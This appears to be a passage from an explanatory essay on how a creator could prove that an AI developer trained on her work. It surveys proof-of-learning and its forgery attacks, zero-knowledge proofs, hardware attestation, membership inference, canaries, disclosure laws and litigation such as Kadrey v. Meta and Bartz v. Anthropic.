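Cryptography can help Ana show that she had forbidden the copying. Her site could get a trusted timestamp for its robots.txt file every day. If a company copied her picture from the site on 10 March, she could show that the file forbidding its crawler existed on 9 March. The timestamp wouldn't prove that her server was sending that file to visitors, but copies in an independent archive could support her claim that it was. The company would then have to explain why it copied the picture anyway, and a claim that it didn't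 know about the ban would be much less convincing.

A notice may also affect how much a US court awards. If a fair use defence fails, statutory damages are normally limited to $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A company that fetched Ana's refusal and ignored it would find it harder to deny that it acted wilfully.

This works without a finding that Ana consented to anything because the signal is a refusal, which needs less proof than a permission. A company that relies on a permission should have to get not only a signed "yes" but also evidence of who holds the rights, such as the contract under which they got them, and a way to check whether the permission has been withdrawn.

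The objection is that this system still leaves most of the work to creators. When the UK government consulted on a similar opt-out rule, respondents said individuals and small businesses couldn't opt out on every platform and for every copy, and the government has since shelved the plan. A European registry of fingerprints would reduce that work, but Ana would still have to know it exists. Shifting the burden of proof also helps her only once she has reason to believe a particular company copied her picture, and the best evidence of that is in the company's own logs.

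## Can anyone check what a model was trained on?

The logs that would settle Ana's case belong to the company, which has little reason to show them to her. Suppose that, as a compromise, it publishes the root of a hash tree over its training data and lets anyone ask for a proof that a particular file is in the tree. A proof that her picture is there would amount to an admission. But if the company tells her that it isn't there, that covers only the files the company chose to hash. It could have trained the model on those files and ten million others, and the root would be the same.

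Showing that a developer used no data beyond its published list takes evidence that connects the list to the finished weights. Even a detailed log may not be enough if the developer writes all of it. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out that a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened, so they want an independent witness to the run.

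### Re-running parts of the training

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each meant to make the model do slightly better on a batch of examples. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the developer keeps a log of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), the examples in each batch and the training settings. A verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next few steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the log. Repeating the steps on graphics chips rarely gives exactly the same weights, so the verifier accepts any result within a distance δ of the logged checkpoint.

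Jia and colleagues meant proof-of-learning mainly for disputes over who owns a model, and argued that forging a training log would take at least as much computing as honest training. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, described forgeries that took less computing, using training examples manufactured to fit a given model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, couldn't get one of those attacks to work, and found that another succeeded only if the verifier let the model differ by 10% after 100 steps. But this group, which included all seven of the original proposers, then built forgeries that worked more reliably and took even less computing. These exploited the fact that the verifier re-ran only the largest updates to save time, which let a forger control which updates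 were checked. The group concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal. Their verifier should learn which data produced the weights, even if the developer spends more computing on the deception than on the training. The developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints, and the verifier applies several checks:

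- **Data order.** A hash of the whole dataset, combined with a short random number, determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order, so the developer can't design examples to steer the weights somewhere convenient.
- **Recent memory.** A model does unusually well on examples it has just trained on, and the effect fades. Each checkpoint should therefore "remember" the data that the log lists just before it.
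- **Size of the change.** An unusually large jump between checkpoints suggests that the log leaves something out or joins two different runs.
- **Re-running.** The verifier repeats the segments that look suspicious.

They tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, or weights, over 18 segments of training. The checks exposed a log that joined two runs, and another that hid the join with invented checkpoints. They also flagged segments in which the developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to use. The researchers then secretly added data to a single segment, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% of programming code. The memory check didn't detect the addition, because a verifier can't test for examples it doesn't know about. But the weights had changed more than usual, and re-running the segment confirmed the discrepancy. The new checks would add about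 1.3% to the computation used in the original run, not counting the re-running.

One picture is a far smaller addition. If a developer adds Ana's picture to one of 1,000 segments, a verifier who re-runs ten at random has a 1% chance of choosing that segment. Even then, the difference might be smaller than the tolerance allowed for hardware noise. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations. The method also requires the company to trust the verifier with all its data and weights.

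In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to close the gap by recording every update. Their software computes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, adds a hash of the batch, and links the records in a signed chain. It also replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. A developer who cheats on one step has a 99% chance of escaping detection, but that chance falls to 37% for 100 steps and below 1% for 500. On a language model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

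Because the chain covers the whole run, a verifier can ask whether the developer used a particular text or left it out. The answer depends on hashes of the data, so a cropped or reworded copy would count as a different item. Liu and Sharma also have to assume that the developer can't forge or modify the checking program, although it runs on the developer's own machines. They obscure its code to make this difficult, but attackers have defeated many earlier programs protected this way.

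### Can two datasets produce the same model?

Suppose a model has a single weight. The software computes a change to that weight from each example in a batch, then applies the average. Ana's picture gives a change of 2 and another picture gives 4, so the weight moves by 3. Two other pictures that give changes of 1 and 5 would also move it by 3. Someone who sees only the weight before and after can't tell which batch the company used.

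Real models have millions or billions of weights, which makes an accidental match unlikely, but a company can search for one. In 2021 Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed that a developer could replace training batches with others from the same dataset and get almost identical weights. They concluded that a company can't prove from the weights that it has removed somebody's data, and that auditors have to check the procedure. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies the same idea to accusations. If Ana says that a model was trained on her picture, the developer may be able to construct a plausible training log that leaves out the picture and ends at nearly the same model.

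Teodora Baluta and colleagues replied in 2023 that the result depends on accepting a nearly identical checkpoint instead of an exact match. They worked out conditions under which no other batch from the dataset could produce exactly the same checkpoint. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including some that the earlier method would have counted as forgeable. They also found that tiny differences grow as training continues, so a forged step that looks close enough can lead to a noticeably different model.

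A verifier who demands an exact match is much harder to fool than one who allows for noise, but exact matches require chips that repeat their calculations perfectly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this adds 1.6% to 8.2% to training time for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. Some ways of splitting larger models across chips are much harder to make repeatable. Committing to the data before training also helps, because a developer who writes the log only after an accusation has time to search for replacement data.

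### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to show anyone the data. The company would publish the root R of its dataset and prove that it knows a dataset D for which:

- H(D) = R, so D is the dataset it committed to
- W = Train(W₀, D), so the declared procedure, starting from weights W₀, produces the published weights W

If W₀ came from a random number generator, it can contain little information from undeclared data. If W₀ is an existing model, the proof doesn't cover that model's training data. The proof also wouldn't show that Ana's picture was used indirectly if D contained images from an AI generator that had trained on it. Adobe's dataset, for example, contained images from Midjourney.

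She would still need to find out whether her picture is in D. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZKAudit, which lets a developer commit to the data and weights, prove that training on that data produced those weights, and then answer auditors' questions with a proof for each answer. To find the crop, the auditor would have to search by fingerprint as well as by hash.

The main obstacle is the computing resources needed, because the proof has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of training on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. This fits on one chip only because the software works through the model one layer at a time.

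Proofs of training that changes all the weights have reached models with tens of millions of parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove each training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

Researchers have proved training steps for much larger models by restricting what changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning, trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves all the calculations in such a step, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues list it as taking 122 to 249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step with several chips, so 10,000 steps would take two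 to four days. Anyone could then check the final proof on a laptop in about a fifth of a second. These proofs cover only the add-on, so even a perfect one won't reveal whether the original model learned from Ana's picture.

Some "proofs of training" cover only the finished model, not the data it was trained on. Liang and colleagues' system proves that a model reaches a certain score on test material that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. The proof takes 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, however long the training lasted, because it covers only one use of the finished model. Liang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could also use the system to measure how well the model predicts a particular text, as a sign of memorisation. The proof would guarantee that the measurement is correct, but not that the developer trained on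 the text.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs could be ready for the largest training runs in about 36 months. The developer would commit to its plan and data in advance and hash its calculations during training. The auditor would install a device to record traffic between the machines, and the developer would then prove only the steps that the auditor picked at random. They estimate that this would cost the developer $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, excluding the proofs. Nobody has built the system, and the design doesn't yet cover several common methods, including reinforcement learning.

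### Hardware that vouches for the software

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The chip can hash the program running there and sign the hash with a built-in key, a process called attestation. A company could run a training program there that hashes each file it loads and signs the final weights together with the list of hashes. An auditor who had read the program's code could then check that an unmodified copy had produced the model.

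Most available protected environments are in ordinary processors, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that training a large model entirely inside one is often impractical. It proposes letting an unprotected graphics chip do the heavy computation while the protected processor recalculates random samples of it. Newer graphics chips have their own protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia's confidential mode, which encrypts the links between processors and graphics chips. The graphics chips release their session keys only after attestation succeeds.

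Hardware attestation is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. Tampering is a particular concern here because the company under suspicion usually has the machines in its own building or rents them. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems. As with a camera, a stolen attestation key would let its holder sign a report about a program that never ran.

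| Method | Largest test | What a verifier has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments | 124 million parameters, with the memory check tried on up to 1 billion | Any hidden data is substantial, and the log is not a forgery |
| Recording every update | 2.02 billion parameters | The developer can't tamper with the checking program |
| Zero-knowledge proof, all weights changing | Tens of millions of parameters | The cryptography holds, and the starting weights contain no hidden data |
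| Zero-knowledge proof, small add-on | 13 billion parameters, for single steps | The same, which is a much bigger assumption for a finished base model |
| Attested hardware | Depends on the chips | The manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted a key |

All of these methods need the developer's cooperation. Ana can't make the company use any of them, and most models already in use come from training runs that nobody recorded in this way.

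### Testing the finished model

An outsider can look for signs of the training data in the model's behaviour. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that models often respond differently to examples they were trained on than to new ones. A membership inference test uses this difference to guess whether a particular item was in the training set. A common version measures the model's loss on the item, meaning how badly the model predicts it, and treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it.

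Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that such a test can't serve as proof. Suppose the model's loss on Ana's picture is very low. To know what that means, she needs the false-positive rate, the probability that the test would accuse a company that hadn't used the picture:

false-positive rate = P(test says "used" | trained without the picture)

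To measure the test's false positive rate, Ana would have to train comparable models on the same data without the picture and count how often the test wrongly indicated that the picture was included. She doesn't know what the other data was, and each new model could cost as much as the original.

For comparison, researchers have tested models on items published after training ended, which the models can't have seen, but newer items also differ in subject and style. Choosing items from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces that difference, but the developer may have collected some sources long before the cutoff. An author could also compare the model's responses to a published work and to unpublished drafts.

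Zhang, Das and colleagues reject the comparison with drafts. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. "Harry Potter" would still score as more familiar on a model that had never trained on the books, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles use the name. Ana's picture has the same problem if newspapers described it or other people photographed the same street.

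Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests also often flag items that closely resemble training examples but were not in the training set. They imagine an investigator presenting a positive test in court, and the company responding with the test's error rate on similar items. If the model trained on a photograph by someone standing beside Ana on the bridge, but not on Ana's, a test might well flag hers too.

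A long passage reproduced by a model is much better evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept this as sound proof if the passage is distinctive and long, for example 50 tokens, and the prompt doesn't already contain it. Such a passage is very unlikely to appear by chance. It shows that the training data contained a copy of the text, but the company may not have taken that copy from the author's own site.

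Failing to extract a work from a model does little to prove that the model wasn't trained on it, because models reproduce only a small part of their training data. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion, using the captions of 350,000 pictures that appeared especially often in its training data, and found about 100 near-copies. Ana's picture, which appeared online in one or two versions, would almost certainly not have been among them.

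### Planting a random string

Ana could have made the statistics easier by preparing before she published. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend planting a "canary", a random string that nobody would otherwise write. She could do it like this:

1. She generates 1,000 random strings and gets a trusted timestamp for the list.
2. She chooses one at random and puts it in hidden text on the page with her picture. She keeps the other 999 private.
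3. When the company releases a model, she measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.

If the model didn't train on her page, her random choice of which string to publish had a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the one the model ranks first. So if the published string does rank first, either the model trained on it or a 1 in 1,000 coincidence occurred. More generally, the probability that the published string ranks in the top k of N strings by chance is at most k/N, so a top-ten ranking among her 1,000 strings would be evidence at the 1% level.

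The calculation needs no comparison model because the randomness comes from Ana's choice, not from the training. But she has to show that her choice was random. The timestamp stops her from filling the list afterwards with strings to which the model happens to assign low probability. She could also use a public lottery draw held after the timestamp to pick the string.

The one-in-1,000 figure is the chance of this result if the company is innocent, which is different from the chance that the company is innocent. If 1,000 photographers tried this on a model that had trained on none of their pages, about one would get a first place. A longer list solves this problem. Zhang, Das and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article, which makes the chance of a false first place one in a billion.

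The method has practical limits. Ana has to plant the string before the crawler arrives, and the company's software may delete hidden text or random-looking strings. The model may not learn a string that appears only once. Ana also needs access to the model's loss, which a company can withhold. Because the string is on her page and not in the picture, the cropped copy on the social network wouldn't contain it. If her string ranked first, that would show that the company trained on the page's text, which is strong reason to suspect, but not proof, that it used the picture too.

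A text watermark can work as a canary spread through a document. If a model trains on enough text that favours certain green words, it starts to favour them slightly too. The owner of the watermark key can then run the ordinary watermark detector on the model's output. Zhang, Das and colleagues report that this can detect watermarked text with high confidence when it makes up as little as 5% of the training text.

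That share is small when an AI company suspects a competitor of fine-tuning a model on its chatbot's answers, but an individual writer's life's work might be only a few millionths of a large dataset. The writer would also have to let software choose some of their words.

### What laws and lawsuits reveal

Disclosure laws require summaries of training data, not lists of works. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template covers the main datasets and types of source. For material collected from the web, most providers must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Ana could probably learn from the summary whether the company had crawled the social network, but a photographer's own website is unlikely to be listed. For models on the market before August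 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind their systems. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. A developer can comply by stating that its data includes copyrighted pictures from the public web, so the summary may not tell Ana anything new.

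Both laws rely on what the developer reports. In a lawsuit, discovery lets each side demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. This has revealed much more than tests of models have. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors suing Meta established that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries and trained its Llama models on them. Even prompts designed to draw out memorised text got the models to reproduce no more than about 50 words from any of the books.

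In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had also bought and scanned printed ones. No test of Claude could have shown which kind of copy it was trained on, because a pirated copy and a bought copy of a novel contain the same words, and a model learns the same things from either.

Discovery is slow and expensive, and a plaintiff needs enough evidence to start a case. It also depends on the company keeping its records in order. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, its lawyers searched the training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the results. But a company that hides or destroys evidence risks penalties from the court, while one that publishes an incomplete dataset root may never be questioned about it.

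### Used without permission?

Suppose Ana's string ranks first, she sues, and discovery turns up her picture in the company's dataset. She has proved that the company used it, but the company may still have had permission. The agency that holds the rights might have licensed its whole archive, or Ana might have accepted terms on another website that allowed training. The law might also have allowed the use without permission, as the EU's exception for text and data mining sometimes does.

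Better tests of the model wouldn't show whether the company had a license for Ana's picture. Training computes the weights W = Train(W₀, D) from the starting weights W₀ and the data D. A licensed copy of the picture has the same pixels as an unlicensed one, so W would be the same either way. Complete proof of the training data would give Ana a list of files, and somebody would still have to find the contract for each one.

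Proving that no contract exists is harder than proving that one does. Ana can testify that she never agreed, but she may not know what her agency signed or what terms she accepted when she opened an account in 2016. The company knows which licence it is relying on, if there is one, and can produce it. Similarly, a defendant in a US copyright case who claims to have had a licence normally has to prove that it existed.
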